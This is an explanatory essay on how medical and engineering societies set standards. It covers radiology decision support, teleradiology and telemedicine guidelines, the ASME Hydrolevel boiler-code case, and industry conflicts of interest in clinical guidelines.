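These results don't apply directly to American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. MASAI used AI to replace some second readings, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a radiologist who reads alone. It will also take years to learn whether finding the extra cancers reduces deaths. But MASAI randomised women and followed them long enough for missed cancers to appear, and nobody had that kind of evidence for CAD when Medicare began to pay for it.

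### Rating the scan before anyone orders it

The second kind of software was meant to influence the doctors who refer patients to radiologists. The ACR's Appropriateness Criteria rate how suitable each type of scan is for a particular clinical situation from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means "usually appropriate" and 1 to 3 means "usually not appropriate". For example, the criteria rate scans as usually not appropriate for new low back pain with no warning signs of serious disease.

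Panels of experts set the scores after reviewing the published evidence. Members score each scan separately, see how the group scored it and then score again, using a procedure developed at RAND, a research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles. Expert opinion may be the main evidence where studies are missing or contradictory, according to *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Female Breast Cancer Screening* (2025).

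Decision-support software puts these ratings into the ordering system. A doctor picks a scan and a reason for it from a menu, and the software shows the rating, sometimes with a better-rated alternative.

In February 2014 the ACR backed a bill that would require doctors to consult such criteria before ordering advanced scans for Medicare patients. Paul Ellenbogen, its board chair, said this would help patients get the right examination without interfering in the doctor-patient relationship. The bill would also have raised doctors' fees by 0.5 per cent a year and phased in any large cuts, as Imaging Technology News' *American College of Radiology SGR Imaging Mammography Clinical Decision Support* (2014) reported. It stalled, but Congress put the requirement into another Medicare law in April.

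The ACR had interests both for and against the mandate. Fewer unnecessary scans would mean less work for radiologists, but the mandate was an alternative to further fee cuts or to insurers' demands for prior approval. The college also licensed a software version of its criteria, so a legal duty to consult such software would create customers for it.

### Why the mandate failed

Under the law, a doctor who ordered a CT or MRI scan had to consult approved software, and the radiologist who performed it had to include proof of this on the bill. Without that proof, Medicare would refuse to pay the radiologist, even if the ordering doctor was at fault. Doctors whose orders most often departed from the criteria would eventually have had to seek permission in advance.

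Medicare was supposed to start the programme in January 2017 but could not get the system ready. It began a penalty-free testing period in January 2020 and extended it repeatedly, partly because of the pandemic. In its payment rules for 2024, it paused the programme indefinitely and withdrew the regulations. Officials explained that Medicare had no workable way to check, as each bill arrived, that the ordering doctor had consulted the software. They feared that Medicare would refuse payment for legitimate scans. The law required this check, so they could not drop it.

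### Did the software change what doctors ordered?

Medicare had tested decision support between 2011 and 2013, before Congress passed the mandate. A 2015 analysis by Peter Hussey and colleagues at RAND covered about 117,000 orders. For the first six months the software rated orders without showing doctors the ratings, and after that it showed them. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated inappropriate fell from 11.1 to 6.4 per cent.

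But the software found no matching criteria for about two-thirds of the orders. As a share of all orders, those it identified as inappropriate fell only from about 4% to about 2%. Doctors may also have learned which menu choices produced a good score, which would improve the ratings without changing the scans they ordered.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Joseph Doyle and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,500 doctors and other clinicians at Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Wisconsin, to see the software's ratings or not. In results published in 2019, those who saw the ratings ordered about 6 per cent fewer of the scans that the software was meant to discourage, but the total number of expensive scans did not change detectably. The ACR had said in 2014 that such systems "are shown to reduce" unnecessary scanning. The trial supports that claim only for a narrow group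 of scans.

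## How did societies set rules for telemedicine?

Telemedicine is medical care at a distance, by video, telephone or the transfer of images and data. The American College of Radiology (ACR) began writing rules for it in 1994. Its technical limits on images are based on what the human eye can see, but its rules on licences, hospital privileges and local presence also protected its members from distant competitors. The American Telemedicine Association (ATA), founded in 1993, had the opposite interest because its members wanted remote care to spread. Nobody seems to have tested whether either body's rules made patients safer.

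### Getting the image across

Teleradiology means sending a scan electronically so that a radiologist somewhere else can read it. It suits small hospitals that can't keep a radiologist on duty all night. Hunter, a retired radiologist, recalls in his history of the field, *Analog to Digital*, that his department at the University of Arizona handled more than a million cases this way between 1997 and 2013, for 35 sites in Arizona and New Mexico.

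The college introduced its teleradiology standard in 1994, according to *Quality care and safety know no borders*. Ritenour and Maidment (1999), in *Lossy compression should not be used in certain imaging applications*, quote the standard's main rule for official readings: "there should not be a significant loss of spatial or contrast resolution" between the scanner and the screen. Some requirements were more exact. A small image such as a CT slice needed at least 512 by 512 points with 8 bits each, enough for 256 shades of grey, according to *Ruling Out Brain CT Contraindications prior to Intravenous Thrombolysis*. Grey-scale monitors had to reach 50 foot-lamberts, or about 171 candelas per square metre.

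The hard question was lossy compression, which shrinks a file by permanently discarding some detail. In 1999 a typical X-ray study was 20 to 100 megabytes. Sending 20 megabytes over a 56-kilobit modem would have taken about 48 minutes (20 × 8,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 2,860 seconds), or under 11 minutes with 4.5-to-1 compression.

Maidment cited research that found lesions as easy to detect at that ratio as in the original. Ritenour argued the other side. Speakers in this debate series do not necessarily hold the views they defend. He argued that "significant loss" was too vague to protect a radiologist in court, and advised doctors to avoid lossy compression for diagnosis until a recognised body issued specific guidance. Maidment's best reply was that rural patients might be worse off with an unskilled reader nearby than with a specialist reading a compressed image.

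The American College of Radiology never set a general figure for how much an image may be compressed. Its *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*, which dates from 2007 and covers all digital imaging, leaves the type and amount of compression to the responsible physician. This is defensible because the tolerable amount depends on the body part, the type of scan and what the doctor is looking for. But it gives radiologists little more legal protection than the 1999 wording did.

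The same standard, last revised in 2022 and amended in 2023, gives exact figures for screens. A screen with pixels P millimetres apart can show at most 1 ÷ (2P) pairs of light and dark lines per millimetre, because each pair needs two pixels. At the recommended spacing of about 0.2 mm, that is 2.5 pairs per millimetre. This is also the finest detail a typical person can see from 60 cm away, so smaller pixels would add no visible detail at that distance. The brightest white on a diagnostic screen should be at least 350 cd/m², about twice the old minimum, and 350 times as bright as the darkest black. For mammograms, the minimum is 420 cd/m².

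A screen can meet these limits without being medical-grade. *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* (2025) reports that medical-grade displays cost $5,000 to $15,000 each and good consumer monitors $500 to $2,000, and that professional guidelines consistently discourage using consumer monitors for primary diagnosis. The college's standard instead sets performance requirements and describes how to calibrate a consumer display. Only two of the seven people who drafted the 2022 revision were physicians, and a rule about pixels seems unlikely to favour local radiologists over distant ones.

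### Licences and hospital privileges

In 1994 the college's council also endorsed efforts by state medical boards to license out-of-state doctors who gave the official reading of a scan done in the state, but it exempted second opinions. The teleradiology standard of the same year went further, calling for radiologists to hold licences at both the sending and the receiving site. *Report of the ACR Task Force on International Teleradiology* (Van Moore, Allen and colleagues, 2005) records that the college softened this in 2003 to licences "as may be required" at both sites.

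The case for requiring a licence in the patient's state is strong. The licence gives that state's medical board power over the doctor, and Van Moore and colleagues considered it the best leverage over a radiologist abroad, whom an American court might be unable to reach. The case for also requiring a licence in the state where the radiologist works is much weaker. Silva, Breslau and colleagues (2013), in *ACR White Paper on Teleradiology Practice*, found no clear legal basis for a state to regulate care that affects only another state's citizens. The current standard's section on physicians' qualifications does not mention licences.

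The college's reasons were partly commercial. Van Moore and colleagues objected that different thresholds for local and remote doctors would create "an uneven playing field and, more troubling, the potential for unequal quality of care". They considered the risk to patients more serious, but they counted unfair competition as a separate harm.

Their task force had met because hospitals were sending night-time scans abroad, where radiologists could read them during the day. Medicare does not pay for readings done outside the United States, so overseas radiologists usually gave a preliminary report and an American colleague issued the final one. The task force considered several arrangements. It accepted one in which a large city group posted one of its radiologists to Abu Dhabi each month to read for its own hospitals and for small practices in neighbouring counties. It also accepted companies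 that did only remote reading, provided the radiologist held a licence in the patient's state and had credentials at the hospital, and the practice had quality checks and liability insurance. It rejected any arrangement without the licence or the credentials.

These conditions were nearly the same for local groups and outside companies, which counts against the suspicion that the college was just protecting its members. The exception was disclosure, where the task force advised practices to consider telling patients and referring doctors about overseas readings by a separate company, but gave no such advice about readings by a group's own radiologist abroad. Patients would have the same reason to want to know in both cases.

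Hospital credentials are a bigger burden for large companies than for local groups. Each hospital checks a doctor's training and record before granting privileges, so a company with 100 radiologists serving 50 hospitals could need 5,000 approvals, while a local group of ten at one hospital needs ten. Since 2011, Medicare's rules have let a hospital rely on checks the remote provider has already done, which removes much of the repetition. In 2013, Silva and colleagues still recommended privileges at every hospital that sends scans, and called the process lengthy and costly.

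### The preference for a radiologist on site

By 2010 half of American radiology practices were outsourcing their night and weekend work, which was the peak. The teleradiology companies, under pressure to grow, began to compete for whole hospital contracts, and some hospitals replaced local groups that had served them for years. The college set up a task force in January 2012, and Silva and colleagues gave the rapid growth of the corporate model as one of the reasons. But in Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology Guidelines Set Standards for Practice* (2013), Silva, who chaired the task force, described its work as an objective exercise, not a response to complaints.

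The white paper stated as a principle that "on-site coverage is preferred". Its best argument was that radiologists not only write reports but also help choose the right scan, supervise technologists, decide on contrast agents and discuss results with the treating doctor. A remote radiologist may also lack the patient's earlier scans, and so may order further tests for something that has not changed in years. Silva and colleagues added that a local doctor's ties to the community encourage better care, which they called an "intangible benefit".

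They warned that full-service remote companies could bring communication errors, incomplete reports and harm to patients, but gave no figures for how often this happened. Hunter, who ran a remote service himself, saw some of the same problems. In his experience, which he calls anecdotal, remote radiologists were often paid by the number of scans they read and were more reluctant than in-house ones to spend time discussing a case. He also thinks the large companies are better at the important task of reaching a patient's doctor at 3 a.m., because their call centres can do it while the radiologist goes on reading.

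Other parts of the white paper had little to do with patients. It suggested that local groups use their contracts to stop a teleradiology company from approaching the hospital directly, and that they require the hospital to disclose any contact with such a company. But it also told local groups that slow reports and poor coverage invite competitors, and that competition from these companies was not necessarily "predatory". One of its eleven authors worked for Virtual Radiologic, a large teleradiology company. The head of StatRad, another such company, called the paper a must-read and told Diagnostic Imaging that remote firms already followed the licensing and staff rules almost universally.

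The college's requirements can be sorted by whom they protect:

| Requirement | The college's reason | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, fine-grained, calibrated screens | The reader must be able to see the detail in the scan | Patients |
| A physician responsible for the choice of compression | Lost detail could hide disease | Patients |
| Access to earlier scans and records | Without them, patients may have needless tests | Patients, though local groups often have the records already |
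| A licence in the patient's state | The patient's state can discipline the doctor | Patients and local radiologists |
| Privileges at each hospital | The hospital can check the doctor and review errors | Patients and local radiologists |
| A preference for on-site radiologists | They do more than write reports | Local radiologists; the benefit to patients is plausible but unmeasured |
| Contract clauses against direct approaches to hospitals | They preserve the group's existing contract | Local radiologists |

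### The American Telemedicine Association

The American Telemedicine Association (ATA) brought together many occupations and industries. *Practice Guidelines for Ocular Telehealth-Diabetic Retinopathy, Third Edition* lists its participants as medicine, universities, nursing and other professional associations, government, the military, and technology and telecommunications companies. For such a mixed group, guidelines were partly a way to win acceptance for telemedicine. Krupinski and Bernard (2014), the latter of whom worked for the ATA, wrote in *Standards and Guidelines in Telemedicine and Telehealth* that guidelines help to convince insurers and legislators to pay for remote care like any other visit, "without excessive regulations".

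The American Telemedicine Association (ATA) published its first guideline in 1999, for pathologists who examine tissue samples remotely. A 2004 guideline on screening for diabetic eye disease became the model for the rest, and the ATA then set up a permanent committee. The committee and the board had to approve each proposed topic, and they asked whether the field had enough documented experience, whether a gold standard existed for comparison, and whether people were ready to do the work. A working group from clinical practice, industry and government then reviewed the literature and wrote a draft. The public had 30 days to comment before the board voted. Most guidelines took 18 months. The ATA later shortened the first stage by bringing the drafters together for a day or two to make anonymous suggestions using brainstorming software.

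The working groups graded each study from A, for a randomised, double-blind trial, to G, for opinion pieces and case reports. The grades guided the wording, in which "shall" marked a requirement, "should" a strong recommendation and "may" an option. Even a requirement applied only where the clinician judged it feasible and practical under local conditions.

Telemental health, mostly therapy and psychiatry by video, was the most popular subject among the ATA's documents. In 2012 people downloaded these documents more than 500 times a month, and the telemental health guideline accounted for about 100 of those downloads. Most people who filled in the download form were doctors or PhDs who were considering telemedicine but did not yet practise it. Guidelines for urgent care followed in December 2014, after companies had begun to sell video consultations directly to the public.

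The evidence behind the ATA's telerehabilitation guidelines, which cover physical, speech and occupational therapy at a distance, was thin. Salahshoori, Jangi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Appraisal of Telerehabilitation Guidelines*, had two assessors mark seven such documents on a standard checklist, with each item scored from 1 to 7. They turned the marks into percentages:

Score = (marks obtained − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100

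The ATA's 2017 principles scored 18 per cent for rigour of development, equivalent to an average mark of about 2 out of 7, and 28 per cent for editorial independence. A 2024 guideline from the American Physical Therapy Association, which represents a single profession, scored 85 and 75 per cent on the same measures. The physical therapists had systematically reviewed published studies, while the ATA had relied on expert consensus. The scores depend partly on what each document reports about how it was developed, and Salahshoori and colleagues did not calculate how closely the two assessors agreed, but marking alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

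Low marks for independence do not prove that companies wrote the text. *American Telemedicine Association's Principles for Delivering Telerehabilitation Services* (Richmond, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) lists eleven authors, most of whom worked for hospitals, health systems and universities. Two worked for private firms, Go2Care and Infinity Rehabilitation.

The ATA has since moved closer to being a trade association. It now describes its members as health systems, universities, technology suppliers and insurers, and its affiliated trade organisation, ATA Action, lobbies. It still writes some guidance. *The ATA’s Principles for Delivering Telerehabilitation Services* (2026), revised in June, requires professionals to tell patients whenever they are dealing with an automated system instead of a person. Like its predecessors, it states that nobody should use it as a legal standard of care.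 Krupinski and Bernard reported, however, that medical boards in New York, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania had put ATA guidelines into their rules or proposed rules, which could turn voluntary advice into a condition of keeping a licence.

### Is remote care as safe?

Remote care is probably as good as usual care for many conditions. Krupinski and Bernard cite Richard Wootton's review of 141 randomised trials, with nearly 37,000 patients, in asthma, diabetes, heart failure and two other chronic diseases. Of the 148 remote services tested, 108 did better than usual care, 38 showed no significant difference, and two did worse. Krupinski and Bernard present this as strong support, but Wootton judged the evidence weak and contradictory, and suspected that researchers had left unfavourable trials unpublished. A small trial that finds no significant difference also does not show that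 two treatments are equally good.

In a better test, published in 2024, Joseph Greer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 patients with advanced lung cancer to palliative care by video or in person. The difference in quality of life between the two groups fell within the margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. The patients had regular appointments with a specialist team, so the result is weak evidence about a single video call with a clinician the patient has never met.

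The evidence on those calls is worse. Between May 2013 and July 2014, Adam Schoenfeld and colleagues had 67 trained people pose as patients on eight commercial websites, with complaints such as a sore throat or back pain. The doctors made the right diagnosis in 76.5 per cent of the 599 visits and followed treatment guidelines in 54.3 per cent. The study had no comparison group of clinic visits, and doctors in clinics also miss diagnoses and ignore guidelines. But it ended five months before the ATA issued its urgent care guideline, so it provides a baseline. Researchers could have sent the same trained patients to the same companies a few years later to see whether care had improved, though they would also have needed clinic visits for comparison.

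In teleradiology, researchers can compare different readers' reports, or readings of the same scans on different equipment. In the brain CT study mentioned above, five neuroradiologists and a trainee read stroke patients' scans on a tablet and on a full workstation, and the results were equivalent. Studies like this support the college's view that having a suitable screen matters more than where it is located. They do not cover missing records, hurried phone calls or the other problems that Silva and colleagues feared.

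Almost nobody has studied the guidelines themselves except by asking people about them. In November 2011 the ATA emailed a survey to 13,177 members and other contacts. Among the respondents, 97 per cent wanted telemedicine to have standards. Of those asked about the effect of guidelines, 63 per cent said they improved outcomes and quality of care, though the survey did not measure outcomes. Krupinski and Bernard acknowledge that the people surveyed were largely "telemedicine converts".

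Compliance is easier to measure. *Performance characteristics and quality assurance considerations for displays used in interventional radiology* tested ten large hospital screens against the college's standard. Six exceeded the contrast ratio of 350 that the college recommends for diagnosis, and two more exceeded 250. Most failed a separate test of whether room lighting washed out the darkest parts of the picture. Doctors use these screens to guide procedures in operating suites, and the study did not check whether patients did worse when the screens were dimmer.

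### The emergency rules of 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the federal government and the states lifted most of the legal limits on telemedicine within weeks. Medicare had mostly limited payment for video visits to rural patients who travelled to a clinic to make the call. It now paid for visits to patients at home anywhere in the country. It also stopped requiring doctors to be licensed in the patient's state as a condition of payment, and most states issued licensing waivers. Federal officials promised not to penalise doctors who used everyday video apps. Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department.

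The societies' guidelines had hardly changed in those weeks, so they can't have held telemedicine back. Payment rules and licensing law had limited its use, much as Medicare's fee, rather than the ACR's advice, had determined how many clinics used detection software on mammograms.

The American Medical Association responded with a playbook for practices starting video visits, and the ATA campaigned to make the relaxed rules permanent. Careful guidance took longer. Four of the seven telerehabilitation guidelines that Salahshoori and colleagues assessed date from 2021 or later. The only one they rated excellent, the physical therapists' guideline, came out in 2024, a year after the federal emergency ended.

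The sudden change caused no obvious disaster. In a study published in 2024, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues compared Medicare patients of health systems that used telemedicine heavily in 2021 and 2022 with patients of systems that used it little. Patients of the heavy-use systems had slightly more visits, slightly fewer trips to the emergency department, and about 1.6 per cent higher spending. The two groups of systems may differ in ways the comparison missed, and the averages could hide harm to small groups of patients.

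Most of the state licensing waivers have since expired. In 2026 a doctor still generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, as the ACR's council wanted in 1994. Licences are now easier to get because about 40 states have joined a compact that speeds up applications, though a doctor who uses it still needs a separate licence, and pays a separate fee, for each state. Physical therapists and psychologists have compacts that let them treat patients across member states without a full licence in each. Under the ATA's 2026 principles, professionals should know which of these routes apply to them. All of these routes are designed for care given by a licensed human, a requirement that Utah has relaxed in a pilot that lets AI renew prescriptions.

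Congress has repeatedly extended Medicare's wider payment rules for telemedicine, but only temporarily, and they lapsed for several weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. A clinic that wants to build a permanent video service therefore has to plan for the possibility that Congress may let the rules expire.

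## Who gains control of a society's standards, and how?

A company that wants to influence a society's standards has to place someone on a committee, pay the people who sit there, or fund the society itself. A profession already holds the committee seats, so its interest in income and territory can shape a rule without anyone arranging it. The best-documented case of company control is a dispute over a boiler part that began in 1971 and cost the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) $4.75 million. In medicine, authors with financial ties to industry recommend drugs and devices about a quarter more often than authors without them, although for guidelines alone that difference could be due to chance. Most medical societies now have rules on conflicts of interest, but many of the societies with the strictest rules have broken them.

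### One letter about a boiler part

A boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode. ASME's code for heating boilers therefore required a low-water cutoff, a device that shuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point in the boiler's glass gauge. For decades McDonnell & Miller, a Chicago firm, had dominated the market for these devices. Its version used a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch.

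In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel, a rival of McDonnell & Miller, began selling a fuel cutoff with a fixed probe. Boiling water surges, so its level can briefly drop below the probe even when the boiler holds plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay so that these dips wouldn't shut off the fuel. In early 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

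The Supreme Court's decision in the lawsuit that followed, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), and Texas A&M University's teaching case for engineering students, *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, describe what happened next. Eugene Mitchell, McDonnell & Miller's vice president for sales, thought he could protect the firm's sales if ASME declared that a time delay violated the code. His colleague John James was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the heating boiler rules, and had played a leading part in writing the relevant paragraph. James suggested approaching the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford boiler insurance company. In early April the three men had dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago, and Hardin agreed with their reading of the code.

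James then drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and Hardin suggested changes. The letter went to ASME under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel. W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who handled such inquiries, followed his usual routine and passed it to Hardin, the chairman of the relevant subcommittee. A chairman could answer without consulting his colleagues if he treated the reply as "unofficial", and Hardin did so. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery on 29 April 1971.

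Hardin wrote that a cutoff had to work "immediately and positively" at the low-water mark, and that a delay would give "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall. An appeals court later pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because a maker can mount the probe higher. If the water can fall by at most half an inch a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a probe a quarter of an inch above the mark will cut off the fuel in time.

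McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed ASME's code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James had replaced Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion, according to Texas A&M University, but he reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a paragraph for the reply. In June ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter. The reply ended with James's paragraph, which warned about delays that were too long. Customers kept avoiding the product.

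The Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, and an ASME committee investigated. The committee never discovered James's part in the original inquiry and concluded that all of the society's officials had acted properly. James revealed his role in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued a few months later, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

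James's employer, McDonnell & Miller, regarded committee work as a way to sell cutoffs. In a November 1973 memo, an executive there recommended keeping him on, citing his skill at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share of more than 70 per cent. He was arguing for James's job and may have exaggerated, since the firm had led the market for decades.

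The Hydrolevel letter concerned one paragraph of a very long code, and the recorded harm was commercial. Some ASME members made a broader accusation. In *ASME Engineers Facing Off*, a newspaper column written after 1972, Nader described a fight between engineers who wanted ASME to put public safety first and leaders who he thought expected loyalty to employers. One dissident, Adolph Ackerman, charged that ASME had sacrificed the boiler code to the nuclear power industry. Nader was campaigning for the dissidents and gave no technical evidence for the charge. His account of employers' influence is plausible, though, because ASME's volunteers depended on their companies for their salaries and for time to work on committees.

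### The ruling, the dissent and ASME's reforms

The parent company of McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle. Its officials believed that the society had gained nothing from the scheme and that paying would encourage nuisance suits. In 1979 a jury set the damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the two settlements and tripled the rest, as antitrust law provides:

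($3.3 million − $0.8 million) × 3 = $7.5 million

An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the award excessive and ordered a new calculation. In May 1982 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that a society must pay for what its volunteers do on behalf of their own employers.

Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion for five of the justices rested on "apparent authority", the principle that an organisation is liable for the acts of an agent whom outsiders reasonably believe to be speaking for it. Customers had believed Hardin's letter because it came from ASME. Blackmun rejected two narrower rules that ASME had proposed. If a society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its volunteers. If it were liable only for conduct meant to benefit the society, it would escape liability in the typical case, where a volunteer acts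 for his employer. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the jury had already found that ASME ratified its volunteers' conduct.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Court was punishing the wrong party. ASME had made no money from the fraud, yet the first award against it was ten times what the firm behind the scheme had paid. Powell also doubted that a voluntary association could supervise its members the way a company supervises its staff, since ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He feared that societies facing triple damages would stop answering questions, which would help neither competition nor public safety.

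Powell's most serious objection was that the ruling threatened safety advice, but ASME kept answering questions about its code. Before the ruling, it had begun publishing its interpretations, and the extra scrutiny exposed technical errors in a few of them, which it corrected. Blackmun cited this as evidence that a society is well placed to prevent abuse. After the ruling, ASME required at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two. It told recipients that they could appeal, and it made staff and committee members sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest rules. Each committee also had to review every two years whether its work served the public. A second trial cut the jury's damages figure to $1.1 million, or $3.3 million when tripled, and the parties settled for $4.75 million after a dispute over lawyers' fees.

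These reforms address the failure of 1971, when one man could answer his own question in private. They would do less to restrain a manufacturer who helps write the code, as James had helped write the paragraph on cutoffs.

### Industry money in medical guidelines

Medical societies publish hundreds of guidelines a year, so researchers can look for patterns that they could not find in a single lawsuit. Researchers usually define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as a consulting fee, will unduly influence professional judgement, whether or not any bias results.

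Drug companies have a clear reason to cultivate the people who write guidelines. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of the society's advice, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook by Ronald Evens, a professor of pharmacy. Evens recommends identifying influential doctors who can help with a drug's launch, and lists drafting treatment guidelines among the things they can do. A doctor who has run a company's trials and lectured at its events may sincerely come to prefer its drug.

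Financial ties are common among guideline authors. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021) combined 37 studies with 14,764 authors and found that 45 per cent had at least one. The share ranged from 6 to 100 per cent across studies. General payments, such as consulting or speaking fees, had gone to 39 per cent of authors, and research money to 29 per cent. Ten of the studies checked for undisclosed payments and found them for 32 per cent of authors.

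Older guidelines often had no conflict-of-interest disclosures. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts. Only one guideline included a disclosure statement.

The best summary of the evidence on whether these ties affect recommendations is Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a 2020 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues. They compared how often documents by authors with and without financial conflicts recommended a drug or device. The risk ratio was 1.26, meaning that documents by conflicted authors made favourable recommendations 26 per cent more often.

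| Type of document | Number compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Reports of drug advisory committees | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If half of the guidelines by authors without conflicts of interest recommend a certain kind of drug, a ratio of 1.26 means that 63 per cent of those by authors with conflicts would too, though the interval for guidelines runs from about 47 to 85 per cent. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* therefore concludes that the influence of conflicts on guidelines remains uncertain. That is fair, but the interval is wide mainly because the comparison included only 86 guidelines. The estimate for guidelines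 matches the one for all documents, and the estimates for all four types of document point in the same direction. The combined result is firmer, although the reviewers had not planned that analysis. They also compared recommendations, not patients' health, so a favourable recommendation may have been the right one.

### Money for the society itself

A society can have a conflict of interest even if the people who write its guidelines do not, because companies sponsor its conferences and pay for its programmes. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 organisations that published 290 guidelines in 2012. Two-thirds of the organisations were professional associations. At least 63 per cent received money from drug or device companies, and 67 per cent solicited it on their websites. Only four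 of the guidelines disclosed that the organisation itself had such ties.

Many society leaders also have financial ties to industry. US law requires drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors, which the government publishes in the Open Payments database. *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry* (Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues, 2020) uses this database to trace payments to 328 board members of ten US societies. It reports that 72 per cent of them received payments, totalling almost $130 million over about six years. About four-fifths of the money was for research, and most of that went to the leaders' institutions.

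The median leader of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, the cancer doctors' society, received $518,000, compared with $212 at the American Psychiatric Association. Leaders of the North American Spine Society received the most in general payments, over $9.5 million in total.

Publishing the payments has not reduced them. Healthcare Brew's *Drug, medical device industry paid physicians $13.2b in 2024* (2025) reported $3.3 billion in general payments for 2024, and its *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* reported $3.92 billion for 2025, about 19 per cent more. These totals cover doctors, other medical professionals and teaching hospitals across the country, so they reveal little about guideline committees in particular. But the increase suggests that disclosure alone has not embarrassed doctors or companies enough to stop the payments.

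### When the profession is the interested party

A profession can write rules in its own favour without any company's money. The clearest American example is the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which barred members from submitting competitive bids. According to Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers could not quote a price before a client had hired them. The Justice Department sued under the antitrust law that Hydrolevel later used.

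The society defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that clients often cannot judge engineering work in advance and will tend to pick the cheapest bid if they can compare prices. An engineer who won with a low bid would then spend less time on the design, and the public would suffer when the structure failed. The argument has some merit, especially because the people under a collapsing bridge had no say in who designed it.

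The National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding applied to every job, however simple, and to clients who were able to judge engineering for themselves. The trial court struck it down without deciding whether bidding made buildings more dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed that a profession could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Engineers could still choose not to bid. The ruling only stopped the society from forbidding members to do so, as Quinn (1980) explained to fellow professionals in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*.

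Nobody in the case had to show how many accidents the bidding ban prevented, so the safety claim went untested. Comparing the ban with the boiler code suggests how to judge such claims. The code also protected established manufacturers from cheaper rivals, but through physical requirements that an inspector could check. The ban set no requirements for the engineering work, and it protected engineers' fees directly but public safety, at best, indirectly. Most cases fall between these two, including the radiologists' preference for colleagues on site.

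The Cochrane review found only one statistical study of guild interest, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (risk ratio 2.10), but the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77, so the true difference could be nothing or almost fivefold. Radiologists earn money from screening and also regularly see cancers that it caught, and the study cannot separate the two influences. Organisations that already favoured screening may also have been more likely to invite radiologists.

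A bigger study would require knowing who wrote each guideline, and societies have often not reported this. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study of 431 specialty-society guidelines, 67 per cent of which did not list the types of professional involved.

Conflict-of-interest forms are poorly suited to guild interest, a profession's stake in the services it provides. The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards, which many societies cite, ask panel members to declare services that provide a large part of their income. Under a strict reading, nearly every radiologist on a mammography panel would be conflicted, and because the standards also say conflicted members should be a minority, radiologists could not make up most of the panel. Researchers also have a stake in theories they have built their careers on. Including several professions on the committee, along with specialists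 in weighing evidence, seems more practical than trying to exclude everyone with a professional stake.

The interests of a society's members can also conflict with those of companies, as they did when the American College of Radiology opposed the extra Medicare payment for digital mammography. A society that resists companies may still be protecting its members' income.

### The case for tolerating ties

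Societies reply that experts without industry ties are too scarce to fill a committee. In cancer medicine this is at least partly true, because the doctors who know a new drug best usually ran its trials, which the manufacturer paid for. Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale, told Healthcare Brew that research payments "are what you want to see", because industry and universities should work together.

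The figures from Moynihan and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of experts without company payments depends on the specialty. Of the 293 board members who were doctors, 58 had no recorded payments. At the American Psychiatric Association, 62 per cent of leaders had none, and the median for leaders of the American College of Physicians was $404. Board members may have different ties from the people who write guidelines. But among guideline authors, general payments are more common than research money, and a doctor can give up speaking fees far more easily than a research programme. A society could bar speaking fees and still have many experts to choose from, though doctors who depend on company grants also have something to lose.
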